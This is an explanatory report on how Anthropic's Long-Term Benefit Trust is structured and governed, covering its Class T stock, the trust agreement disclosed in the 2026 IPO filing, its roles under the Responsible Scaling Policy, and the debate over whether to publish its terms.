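# Public disclosure about the workings of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

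## What the Trust is and which documents govern it

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust, or LTBT) is a body of up to five people with the power to elect a majority of the board of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. The trustees own no shares in the company. Anthropic announced the arrangement in September 2023 as a way to hold itself to its stated mission, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trust agreement, the contract that sets out the trustees' powers and duties, stayed private for the next three years. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed a trust agreement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as an exhibit to the prospectus for its first sale of shares to the public. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that trading began on 19 November.

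*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) listed four trustees on 21 October: Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the Trust; Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security; former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke; and Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat had been vacant since Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left in August for a job at Anthropic.

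### A company, a class of stock and a trust

A corporation's board of directors chooses and oversees the chief executive. Stockholders normally elect the directors, and can remove or sue them. Anthropic argued in its 2023 announcement that these rights, which belong to stockholders alone, push directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but the general public has no contract with it and cannot charge it for the harm it does. Anthropic therefore gave some of the stockholders' usual rights to a body with no financial stake in the company, which it created using existing legal forms in Delaware, the state where it is incorporated.

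One of these forms is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against a public purpose stated in its founding document and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company was worth, by its own advisers' estimate, that refusing would have breached the directors' duties, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that worry against the price. Few such companies trade on a stock exchange. The eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade do, but they are far smaller than Anthropic, which was expected to be worth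 $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article from the day after the filing.

Under this corporate form, directors must balance competing interests, but they decide how much weight each one gets, and only stockholders can vote them out. Anthropic acknowledged this weakness in 2023, writing that the form allows directors to consider the public without making them answerable to it. The other two parts of the structure are meant to provide that accountability.

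The Trust is the only holder of Anthropic's Class T stock, a class of shares that carries the right to elect and remove certain directors, called the Class T directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus of 26 October, states that the class has no economic rights and no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the Trust held 1,000 Class T shares until September 2026, when a change to the company's founding document turned them into one. The single share has the same power over the board as the thousand had, and in October 2026 that power covered four of the seven seats.

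The offering introduced further classes of stock, two of which matter for the Trust. Class F is a single share, held by a company of Anthropic's seven co-founders, that carries 50.1% of the general stockholder vote. That majority counts in electing the remaining directors but not the Class T directors. Class E goes to employees other than the co-founders, has no economic rights and votes only on a few matters. Members of the public bought Class A stock, which has one vote per share. Class N is mostly for strategic business partners and generally has no vote.

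The Trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a post by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who helped design the arrangement, cites the Delaware statute that provides for such trusts and explains that the Trust's purpose mirrors the company's. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can go to court if the trustee neglects them. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so someone else must be able to enforce its terms. The lawyers write that the trust agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, a list that does not include members of the public.

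The trustees hold the Class T stock to further the Trust's purpose, use it to choose most of the board, and leave the board to run the company under its duty to balance. Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not expect the Trust to step into day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Besides the vote, the trustees have a right to advance notice of certain major company actions and can request information and resources from the company, within limits. An Administrative Trustee, a Delaware trust institution separate from the five trustees, has a narrow role that keeps the Trust under Delaware's courts and law.

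### The map of documents

This information is spread across several documents. The certificate of incorporation, or charter, is the company's founding document. It creates the classes of stock and states the public purpose. The bylaws set the procedures of the board and of stockholders' meetings. The trust agreement sets out the trustees' powers and duties and the ways in which others can change the Trust. A voting agreement is a contract among stockholders on how they vote their shares. Morley and colleagues also mention an agreement between the trustees and the company on access to information, and investors have a separate investors' rights agreement. The last documents are whatever records the trustees make of their own meetings.

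The table shows the status of each of these when the company went to the public markets. Its last column follows the inventory of the prospectus's 33 exhibits in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

| Document | Who holds it | Did the law make it public before the offering? | Among the October 2026 exhibits? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charter | The state of Delaware and the company | Yes, anyone could buy a copy | Yes |
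| Bylaws | The company | No | Yes |
| Trust agreement | The trustees and the company | No | Yes |
| Information-access agreement | The trustees and the company | No | Not as a separate item |
| Voting agreement | The company and the stockholders who signed it | No | Not under that name; there is a stockholders' agreement |
| Investors' rights agreement | The company and its investors | No | Yes |
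| The Trust's minutes | The trustees | No | No |

The charter is the exception because a Delaware corporation is formed by filing one with the state. Delaware does not require corporations to file their bylaws or the contracts that stockholders sign with each other. The Trust did not have to file anything publicly either, as loops pointed out three weeks before the prospectus appeared. Federal law did not require Anthropic to publish these documents while it was private, because the duty to publish a prospectus with its exhibits applies to companies that offer shares to the public. Anthropic submitted the first draft of its prospectus to the SEC confidentially in June 2026.

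The charter was hard to interpret without the other documents, because they depend on one another. loops found that the charter uses the word "Founders" as the voting agreement defines it, and that agreement was not public. The charter also exempts the Trust's entry into the agreement from its restrictions on transferring stock, which implies that the Trust had signed it. loops suggested that, if so, the agreement might have bound the trustees to choose directors in a particular way, but could not confirm this from the charter.

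There was a similar problem with the supermajority provision, which lets a large enough share of stockholders change or end the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic and its lawyers had disclosed in 2023 that the provision existed, but not the percentages it required. Discussion has continued since the filing, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

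When companies file a material contract with the SEC, they may black out parts that they treat as private or confidential and that are not material to investors. Rijo reports that Anthropic heavily redacted its commercial agreements, including prices and revenue targets.

The table omits two other kinds of document because they do not set the Trust's legal powers. One is the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published policy on managing catastrophic risks from its models. It gives the Trust certain roles, but the company can revise it. The other is a report that Delaware requires every public benefit corporation to give its stockholders at least once every two years. The report must describe how the company has promoted its public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. It must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts relevant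 to those standards and an assessment of how well the company did.

The statement goes to stockholders, and the company need not publish it unless its charter or bylaws say so. The statute also requires no disclosure about a trust that elects directors, so a public benefit corporation could comply in full without telling the public anything about such a trust. Anthropic (2026) has since gone further by publishing a *Public Benefit Report*, which it plans to repeat every year. The report closes with a commentary from the Trust, so the trustees now have a regular place to address the public, though no Delaware rule prescribes what they should say there.

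### Rules and conduct

Some people who want the Trust to be more open want to see its rules, including how the trustees appoint directors, what they can ask the company for, and who can override them. Others want to know about its conduct, meaning what the trustees have discussed, advised and decided. The two require different evidence, and it is easy to mistake an answer about one for an answer about the other.

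Before the filing, the Trust's rules were hard to establish from public sources. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts three public sources of information on the Trust, including the company's announcement and the lawyers' post. Four days before the prospectus came out, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the Trust opaque and said its terms were undisclosed. It also said the trustees could block important decisions. Anthropic's announcement had mentioned only a right to advance notice, and loops presumed that the notice was meant to let the trustees act through the directors they elect. The governing documents are needed to determine whether trustees can veto a decision themselves or must persuade a board to do it.

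The Trust's rules do not explain the trustees' conduct. One of the Trust's four board seats fell vacant in May 2026, when the director Jay Kreps resigned, and in early October loops noted that the trustees had still not filled it. Under the rules, filling the seat is the trustees' job, but only they, and perhaps the company, could explain why it stayed empty for five months. They may have been searching carefully, waiting for the offering, or not paying much attention, and the trust agreement is consistent with all three.

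The stock market listing makes a little more of the trustees' conduct visible. A listed company must promptly report to the SEC when directors join or leave its board, so public filings will now show the results of the trustees' main power. The filings won't include the trustees' deliberations, and neither Delaware law nor federal securities law requires trustees in this position to publish minutes or the advice they give to management. Anyone who wants to know how the Trust has behaved has to rely on appointments, what trustees choose to say, and what the company does.

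### Chronology of disclosures

Most of the dated disclosures concern the rules. The announcements of new trustees are the main exception.

- September 2023: Anthropic announces the Trust and names its five initial trustees.
- 28 October 2023: Morley and colleagues publish their outline of the trust agreement.
- 21 January 2026: Anthropic (2026) announces that Cuéllar has joined the Trust.
- 1 June 2026: Anthropic (2026) announces the confidential submission of its draft prospectus.
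- 9 July 2026: Anthropic announces Bernanke's appointment.
- September 2026: Anthropic amends its charter, which remains available from Delaware.
- 26 October 2026: Anthropic files the public prospectus, with the trust agreement as an exhibit.
- 2 November 2026: the company revises the prospectus in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).
- 17 November 2026: Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) adds a price range and leaves the cover page's description of the Trust as it was in October.

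## What Anthropic and its lawyers have said

Three accounts from 2023 supplied most of what outsiders knew about the Trust before the prospectus. The earliest was Dylan Matthews's Vox article, *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* (2023), published on 17 July after Anthropic gave him an early look at the plan. Anthropic published its own announcement on 19 September, and its outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, published a post on 28 October. The three accounts do not independently confirm one another, because the lawyers had helped draft the trust agreement and Matthews relied on the company for his description.

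Anthropic wrote in the announcement that its 2021 agreement with its first investors already provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee". The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company used the time until then to look for suitable trustees and for weaknesses in the legal design.

### Seats on the board

Anthropic created the Class T stock when it closed its Series C fundraising round in 2023. In the same round, it created a board seat for Series C and later investors. The Trust's share of the board would grow at milestones based on time and fundraising, and would reach a majority within four years in any event. Anthropic argued that a young company often works best with few people to satisfy, that its effects on outsiders grow as it matures, and that a gradual start would leave room to correct mistakes. The announcement did not include the dates or sums for the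 milestones, or the size of the board.

Morley and colleagues wrote that the Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. Matthews had already reported in Vox which seats these would be. In July 2023 the board had four members: the chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, who represented common stockholders; Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who represented the earliest investors; and Yasmin Razavi, the venture capitalist who led the Series C round. Matthews reported that the Trust would elect a fifth director that autumn and later take over the right to fill Daniela Amodei's and Muehlhauser's seats.

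Trust-appointed directors became a majority of the board within the four-year limit, but not in the way the 2023 accounts suggested. Anthropic announced in the first half of 2026 that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had created the majority. In October 2026 Daniela Amodei was still listed as a director elected by common stockholders, on a board that had grown to seven.

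A majority of seats also may not give the Trust a majority of votes on important decisions. *Anthropic Observations*, a commentary on the Vox report, asks how easily the Trust could find three directors who would vote together, given that the Amodeis had two votes and needed only one more.

### The people who hold the power

According to Anthropic, the board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing. They were Shah, who has chaired the Trust from the start; Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation; Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action; Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center; and Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US. Trustees would serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees would elect their successors.

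The company's general counsel, Brian Israel, told Vox that some observers had joined the board in making the first selection, and Matthews reported that Anthropic's executives could not veto later ones. According to the lawyers, trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive about new appointments and consider their views, but the trustees make the decision. Morley and colleagues compared this to how hospital boards replace their members, and said the one-year terms were meant to make trustees reassess each other often. Neither they nor Anthropic said whether anyone could remove a trustee during the year, or how many terms one person could serve.

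Matthews reported that trustees would receive "modest" pay, and that nobody could sell the Class T stock or collect dividends on it. The lawyers, however, wrote in a footnote that the shares carried a very small financial claim. That claim no longer existed by the time of the 2026 prospectus.

### Notice, information and the missing veto

Anthropic wrote that the Class T stock came with "protective provisions", by which it meant the trustees' right to advance notice of certain actions. In start-up financing the phrase usually refers to a stronger right, investors' power to block certain decisions, such as a sale of the company. Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers published which actions require notice or how far in advance the trustees must receive it. With three months' notice of a merger, trustees could argue with the directors and, if that failed, replace some of them, but they could do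 little with a day's notice.

The company's announcement had left out the trustees' right to request information and resources. According to the lawyers, the trustees can request anything "reasonably appropriate" to the Trust's purpose. The lawyers said the company can refuse for certain purposes, such as keeping customers' information confidential or avoiding expense or effort clearly out of proportion to the benefit. They didn't say whether there were other grounds, or who would settle a dispute over a refusal.

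Vox made the Trust sound more powerful. Matthews wrote that the hope was for a financially disinterested board to act as a kind of "kill switch" against dangerous AI. Anthropic and its lawyers did not use that term, and nothing they disclosed in 2023 would let the trustees halt a model except through the directors they elect.

### Changing the Trust and enforcing its terms

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to other companies. It did not say what results would count as success or failure, or promise to publish any. Because the Trust was an experiment, the company made it possible to change.

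Morley and colleagues described the ways of changing the Trust more precisely than the company had. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on an amendment. The trustees and the directors can also agree on one, but only until the trustees gain the power to elect most of the board. The announcement had not mentioned this cut-off, and the lawyers gave no reason for it. A plausible reason is that the trustees would afterwards be making agreements with directors they had chosen. The only other way is the supermajority provision. The same procedures cover the trust agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the Trust and the company, so nobody can weaken the Trust by amending a document with looser rules.

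Anthropic justified the supermajority provision by arguing that people rarely get a new structure right at the first attempt. It said the required majorities would rise as the Trust gained power, because there would then be more experience to draw on and more at stake. Its lawyers repeated this reasoning and added that the provision protects stockholders' interests against the trustees' actions. On Anthropic's explanation alone, the provision could be a precaution for a trial period, but the lawyers described a permanent limit on the trustees, since experience does not make protecting stockholders obsolete. Neither said which shares would count towards the undisclosed percentages, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that nobody can assess the provision without knowing the thresholds.

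The announcement did not mention enforcement. The lawyers said that the company and certain long-standing stockholders can enforce the Trust, but did not say how large a stake the stockholders need or how long they must have held it.

The choice of enforcers favors investors over the public. If trustees sacrificed too much profit to the mission, stockholders would have a motive to sue and, if they met the conditions, the right to do so. If trustees let the company neglect the public, the right to sue would belong to the company and its investors, who might well be gaining from the neglect. An investor who cared about the mission could still bring a case.

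### From choosing directors to "providing a check"

When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it said the Trust had authority to "select and remove" part of the board. Anthropic expected the trustees to focus mainly on extreme events and long-range questions. For example, it wrote, the Trust could make sure leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against attacks by states, rather than put being first to market above everything else.

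Anthropic has since included a standard paragraph about the Trust in its appointment notices. When Richard Fontaine joined in 2025, the company wrote that the Trust helps it by selecting directors and by "advising the Board and leadership" on how to maximize AI's benefits and mitigate its risks. It used almost the same sentence for Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar in January 2026. In the Narasimhan notice a few months later, Anthropic did not mention advice and wrote that the Trust exists to keep its governance responsibly balanced between financial success and its mission.

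By July 2026, when Ben Bernanke joined, Anthropic was describing the Trust at greater length. It wrote that the Trust works to hold the company to its mission, "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI", and that trustees advise the board and management on "critical decisions", particularly those about risks and effects on society.

The company had already written in 2023 that the board would benefit from the trustees' expertise, but it then treated advice as a side benefit of a body whose main job was to choose directors. From 2025 it described advice alongside that job. The four notices no longer mentioned the power to remove directors, although the Class T stock still carries it. They also omit the supermajority provision. A change in the standard paragraph is therefore poor evidence of a change in the trustees' legal powers.

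Anthropic also did not specify in the Bernanke notice whether "check" means a power to stop a decision, a power to punish the people who made it, or a right to object. It did say that Bernanke would contribute to its economic research, which would give a trustee a closer view of the company's work but also make him a participant in some of what the Trust oversees.

### Written roles in the Responsible Scaling Policy

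The Responsible Scaling Policy is more specific. Anthropic published the first version the day it announced the Trust, and said then that the board must approve any changes after consulting the trustees. The third version, from February 2026, introduced Risk Reports, in which the company assesses its models' dangers every three to six months and explains whether the benefits justify going ahead.

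GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, says in its commentary *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that this edition requires both the board and the Trust to approve one of these reports if the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk. Marginal risk is the danger that Anthropic's models add to what other companies' models already pose. A second opinion is most valuable for this kind of argument because a company can judge its own contribution small even when it thinks the total danger is high.

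Anthropic extended the Trust's role on 29 April 2026 with version 3.2. It gave the trustees the right to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers, and it made regular briefings for them a formal requirement. About ten weeks later, the company first used the phrase "providing a check" in an appointment notice, but it did not connect the phrase to these changes.

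Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps all of these roles. The table lists them beside the board's.

| Matter | The trustees' role | The board's role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes to the policy | Give their views | Approves |
| Ordinary Risk Report | Receive it after management approves it | Receives it after management approves it |
| Risk Report where marginal risk plays a major role | Must approve | Must approve |
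| Choice of external reviewers | Must approve | Gives its views |
| External review beyond the required minimum | Can request one, which the company will then carry out | None stated |
| Plans for model training, tests and safeguards | Receive regular briefings | None stated |
| Staff reports of possible breaches of the policy | None stated | Receives quarterly updates |

The trustees ordinarily see a Risk Report after the main decision has been made. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, "will make the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any plans that follow from it. They then send the report, their decision and the feedback they received from staff to the board and the Trust.

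The exception for marginal risk, which requires "explicit approval of the Risk Report by the Board and LTBT", is the closest thing to a veto in any of the company's descriptions of the Trust. How often it applies depends on what counts as a "major role". The policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, so a manager could decide whether the trustees' consent is needed. The policy also does not specify what happens to a model already in use if the trustees refuse.

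The company promises to "consult with the Board and obtain the approval of the LTBT" on outside reviewers, but changes to the policy itself must be "approved by the Board in consultation with the LTBT". The board could therefore take away the trustees' say over reviewers, or over Risk Reports, after consulting them. Anthropic calls the policy a voluntary framework, and the roles it gives the trustees are much easier to withdraw than the rights attached to the Class T stock. The main protection for those roles is the Trust's power over the board, since directors who removed one would risk losing their seats.

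Anthropic commits to publishing each new version of the policy with a record of the differences, so outsiders can see when these roles change. But they may not be able to tell when the trustees exercise them, because a review at the Trust's request can be "public or private", and the policy does not require the company to make public its briefings to the trustees or whether they have refused to approve a report or a reviewer.

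### Evidence from an interested party

A company's description of its own governance is good evidence of what it has publicly promised and when. The four-year deadline for a Trust majority was one such promise, and anyone could check it against the board in 2026. Admissions that weaken the company's case are also somewhat credible. Anthropic had little reason to invent a power for stockholders to override the Trust, so its statement that one existed was more informative than a phrase like "providing a check", which any company would gladly use about itself.

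Omissions from such an account are harder to interpret. The September announcement did not cover enforcement or the trustees' access to information, but five weeks later the lawyers disclosed terms on both. Readers who had assumed from the omission that no such terms existed would have been wrong. A summary can also go out of date, and Anthropic had no general duty to correct this one when the underlying contract changed. When loops described the trustees' terms of office in October 2026, its source was still a sentence from the 2023 announcement.

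The lawyers knew the text and were open about their role, but they were summarising their own work for a client. Wilson Sonsini, where Berger and Simmerman were partners, is listed as counsel on the cover of Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus. Their post is a reason to believe that the provisions they described existed in 2023, but it doesn't replace an assessment by a lawyer who had no part in the design.

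In the foreword to Anthropic's 2026 *Public Benefit Report*, Daniela Amodei wrote that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take" the company's progress towards its mission "on faith", and the report offered evidence of that progress. The corresponding evidence for the Trust's powers is the wording of the agreement, including the percentages and conditions that the company and its lawyers left out in 2023.

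## Requests for the trust agreement and the arguments about publishing it

In May 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, a website that scored AI companies on safety, asked Anthropic to publish that wording. His 27 May post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that all the information then public was consistent with a Trust that would lose its powers as soon as it did something stockholders disliked. He added that stockholders might never need to use their power over the trustees, because the threat could be enough.

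He asked about details missing from the 2023 accounts. He wanted to know what percentages the supermajority provision for amendments required, and suspected that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, held enough shares to meet them easily. On enforcement, he quoted the lawyers' sentence about the company and long-standing stockholders and wrote that he did not know what it meant. He also pointed out that Vox had reported a fifth director would join the board in autumn 2023, and that Anthropic had never said whether this happened or who currently sat on the board or the Trust.

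Stein-Perlman asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, especially the rules for changing the Trust, to promise to announce any changes, and to describe the Trust's current state. If the company would not release the whole text, he suggested that it release the percentages or let an auditor read the agreement and publish an opinion. He objected to the secrecy but did not ask for a stronger Trust. He wrote that perhaps some other group should have power over the trustees, in case they did something illegitimate or simply to satisfy investors.

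Stein-Perlman (2024) published *Questions for labs* on 1 May, a week after sending the questions to several AI companies. He asked Anthropic how stockholders could abolish the Trust, whether they could replace directors, how much of the company Google and Amazon held, and why none of this was public. One person replied, in a personal capacity, but answered none of the questions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, later sent corrections and two pieces of unpublished information, but Stein-Perlman wrote that most of his questions for the company remained unanswered.

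### Replies to the post

Nobody in the comments on the May post wrote as a trustee or on Anthropic's behalf. Stein-Perlman reported there that one employee, Hatfield-Dodds, had told him he expected the company to publish more about its governance, but the comment gave no date. Another commenter, who had often asked staff to clarify the company's commitments, said that a general policy barred them from giving any answer that might look official. If so, the lack of staff replies is weak evidence about the agreement, since employees would have kept quiet whatever it contained.

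Anthropic released some of the missing facts that week. Two days after the post, it announced that the Trust had elected Jay Kreps to the board, and it began listing its directors and trustees on a main page of its website. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME that the Trust elected one of five directors and would elect two from July and three from November, because the company had already passed the relevant fundraising milestones. Israel also said that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares, so their holdings would not count towards a supermajority.

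Stein-Perlman wrote in an update that he no longer cared about the milestones. He was still worried about investors, and now wanted to know who owned the voting shares and how that might change. Israel had ruled out two large companies as owners but had not revealed how many votes the remaining stockholders needed. One reader was about 75% confident that Anthropic had timed the Kreps announcement in response to the post. Stein-Perlman thought the timing was a coincidence or the result of questions inside the company.

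Several commenters debated the word "powerless". One said it would apply only if investors could stop the trustees with something as easy as a simple majority, and put the chance of that below 5%. He compared the Trust to a US president, who has real powers even though Congress can override a veto. Another thought readers should put the chance that the Trust was powerless above 10%, and took that to be the post's main point. A third, drawing on experience of boards in general, wrote that few work well and that outsiders can rarely tell which ones do. This commenter concluded that people should expect a new structure to be mediocre until they see good evidence that it isn't, even if that evidence is hard to supply.

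### Requests from late 2024 to October 2026

Later in 2024, Stein-Perlman's *Asks for Anthropic* repeated the request along with about twenty others, most of them about testing and security. He wrote that he considered Anthropic the best of the leading AI companies on safety and had directed his requests to it because it was the most likely to listen. He complained that the company took credit for the Trust without publishing enough to show that it worked.

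Hatfield-Dodds replied that changes to the Trust would require an update to the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic publishes that policy, so the public would presumably learn of a change. This partly met Stein-Perlman's wish for a promise of notice, but it did not address the request for the agreement. It is also unclear which changes the assurance covered, since the policy's wording could stay the same if stockholders lowered the majority needed to overrule the trustees.

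In 2026 the prospect of a public offering gave outsiders a new reason to expect disclosure. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston returned to the discussion of the May 2024 post and asked how much of the structure the law would require Anthropic to disclose, guessing "a lot". Only three trustees were then in office, and Kingston wondered whether a supermajority of investors had reduced the size of the Trust. Vacancies were a simpler explanation, but without the agreement and a promise to announce changes, he could not rule out that investors had acted.

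On 7 October, after working through the charter, loops asked for the trust agreement and the voting agreement to be published at once, but thought that waiting a month or two until the offering would not be so bad.

In the *Wall Street Journal* article that Bilanz published in German on 22 October, Theo Francis wrote that executives had recently pitched investors on Anthropic's fast-growing revenue and improving technology, while details of the Trust stayed largely hidden. Most of the earlier interest in the agreement had come from people worried about AI safety, but anyone thinking of buying the shares now had a financial reason to read it.

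### The argument from non-publication

The May 2024 post also drew a conclusion from the secrecy itself. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Publishing the agreement, or only the percentages, would cost Anthropic very little.
2. If the terms gave the trustees secure powers, publishing them would improve the company's reputation.
3. Anthropic knew that the public needed the terms to judge the Trust, and withheld them.
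4. The terms are therefore probably weak.

Stein-Perlman wrote that he could hardly imagine publishing the trust agreement would do much harm unless the details made Anthropic look bad. Several other reasons for not publishing it are possible, but people have offered only some of them, mostly as arguments about disclosure in general.

| Possible reason for withholding the agreement | Who has offered it |
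| --- | --- |
| The terms are weak | Stein-Perlman |
| The terms are strong and would worry investors | A commenter on the May 2024 post |
| Legal caution | A commenter on *Questions for labs*, about a related question |
| A habit of keeping company information private | A commenter on *Asks for Anthropic*, about the company's policy in general |
| Lack of staff time | Hatfield-Dodds, about public communication in general |
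| A promise of confidentiality to investors | No known source; only a possibility |
| Negotiations that could still change the terms | No known source; only a possibility |

Publishing the agreement would probably have taken little work. Hatfield-Dodds fairly pointed out that explaining company policy takes busy people's time, but lawyers had already written the agreement, and a few percentages would have fitted in a sentence. The commenter who raised legal concerns was responding to a question about what Anthropic owes its stockholders, and warned that answering in writing without the legal department would be a terrible idea. That is a good reason not to improvise a summary, but a weaker reason to withhold the text that a summary might get wrong.

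Investors might have agreed to terms on the condition that they stayed private, in which case Anthropic would have needed their permission to publish them, though nobody is known to have said so. Unfinished negotiations are another plausible reason for not publishing the agreement, because the company had raised $7 billion in the year before TIME's article and expected to need more. New investors might have wanted different rules, and a published agreement would have made any concession visible. This explanation better fits the last months before the offering, when Kingston and loops both expected the structure to change again. It could account for more than two years without publication only if it applied to one funding round after another.

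The simplest explanation for keeping the agreement private is habit, since private companies rarely publish contracts about who controls them. In the discussion of *Asks for Anthropic*, a commenter whom others addressed as an employee defended a stricter rule, that everything should be confidential by default. The commenter cited the "unilateralist's curse" (if many people can each release a secret, the least cautious of them decides for everyone) and the risk that harmless facts can give away sensitive ones. Both are good reasons to stop individual employees from deciding what to reveal, but they matter much less when a company decides, with its lawyers' help, whether to release one document. A critic in the same discussion accepted the default and replied that it obliged Anthropic to work harder to find what it could safely publish.

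The assumption about reputation is the weakest part of the argument, because Anthropic has more than one audience. A commenter on the May 2024 post suggested that the terms might be *strong*, and that publishing them would make Anthropic look vulnerable to a crisis like the one OpenAI had just been through. OpenAI's board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and reinstated him five days later under pressure from staff and investors. According to TIME, Anthropic's investors and clients asked Israel the weekend after the firing whether the same could happen at Anthropic. Israel told them it could not, partly because directors elected by the Trust still have duties to stockholders.

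Stein-Perlman answered that Anthropic sometimes boasted of the Trust's independence and of some investors' dislike for it, and that he had never heard anyone at the company give this explanation. Another comment pointed out that the major investors presumably knew the terms already. Both replies have some merit, but customers, employees and future investors probably did not know the terms. Anthropic was assuring the public that the Trust could hold the company to its mission, while assuring investors that the Trust would not throw the company into chaos. Publishing the exact terms was likely to disappoint one group or the other, so Anthropic had a motive to stay vague whether the agreement was strong or weak.

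How much the secrecy proves depends on how much likelier it is when the terms are weak:

odds of weak terms after the secrecy = odds before × (chance of secrecy if the terms are weak ÷ chance of secrecy if they are strong)

Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of private companies with weak terms would keep them secret, and so would 80% of those with strong terms. Someone who saw a 50% chance that a company's terms were weak should raise it only to about 54% on learning that they are secret. Refusing a specific request for only the percentages is stronger evidence of weak terms, because most of the innocent explanations apply less to a couple of numbers. If 95% of companies with weak terms would refuse that request but only half of those with strong terms would, the estimate should rise from 50% to about 66%.

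Israel's interview also somewhat supports Stein-Perlman's conclusion. A rule of confidentiality by default would have kept the general counsel from discussing who could vote on the Trust. Israel disclosed the reassuring fact about Amazon and Google but not the percentages, though TIME may never have asked for them. The argument justified more suspicion than readers would have had from the company's announcement alone, but it could not show that the terms were weak.

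Anthropic's critics also had reasons for publication that apply whatever the agreement says. Anthropic was using the Trust as evidence of its own trustworthiness, and has described it as providing "impartial oversight" since early in the company's history. Stein-Perlman thought that a company making such claims should let people check them. The argument from loops was that the public purpose in Anthropic's charter gives everyone an interest in who controls its models. The foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) accepts a similar principle, that the company owes the public "an honest accounting of our work".

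### The case for confidential deliberation

Stein-Perlman and loops asked for the trust's rules, and Stein-Perlman also asked for basic facts such as who sat on the board. Neither asked in these posts for minutes of the trustees' meetings. The case for keeping minutes private is much stronger than the case for withholding the agreement, and it should not count as a reason to withhold the agreement.

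To choose a director, trustees have to compare candidates who may not know they are being considered, and to remove one, they have to talk frankly about that person's failings. They may also need to discuss security weaknesses or a model's dangerous abilities before its release. If minutes were going to be public, managers would want to make more use of the company's right to withhold information, which Morley and colleagues described, and trustees would know less about the company they supervise.

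Publishing the minutes would change them too. Hatfield-Dodds wrote in his reply to *Asks for Anthropic* that he showed even his forum comments to several colleagues and often redrafted them, to avoid misleading readers or revealing secrets. Trustees who expected to be quoted would probably do the same, or hold the real discussion before the meeting started.

But private deliberation protects lazy trustees as well as careful ones. One participant in that discussion complained of repeatedly hearing that Anthropic's conduct would look better to someone who knew what was happening behind the scenes, a claim outsiders cannot check. The trustees could partly answer this objection by publishing outcomes but not their deliberations: whom they appointed or removed, when they refused a formal approval, and who recused themselves over a conflict of interest.

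Minutes would also be a poor substitute for the agreement. The law professor Jesse Fried, whose criticism of OpenAI's governance was reported by Fortune (2026) in June, argues that such arrangements have to work for decades, so people should not judge them by whoever is in office now. Minutes might show that the present trustees are diligent, but only the agreement can show what their successors will be able to do and who will be able to stop them.

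### Meta's published trust agreement

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, provides a precedent for publishing this kind of trust agreement. In 2019 it set up a Delaware purpose trust, the same legal form as Anthropic's, to fund and protect the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts. The board's *Deed of Amendment* (2023) is public and has the full trust agreement attached.

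Meta's published trust agreement contains the kind of rule that Stein-Perlman wanted from Anthropic. Meta cannot revoke the trust or amend the agreement alone. The individual trustees can amend the agreement when they think its purpose requires it, but only with the consent of Meta and the corporate trustee, a Delaware trust company. The agreement also covers the trustees' appointment, removal, pay, meetings and records. The 2023 deed gives the new wording of each altered clause and lists the dates of three earlier amendments, so outsiders can see when the rules changed.

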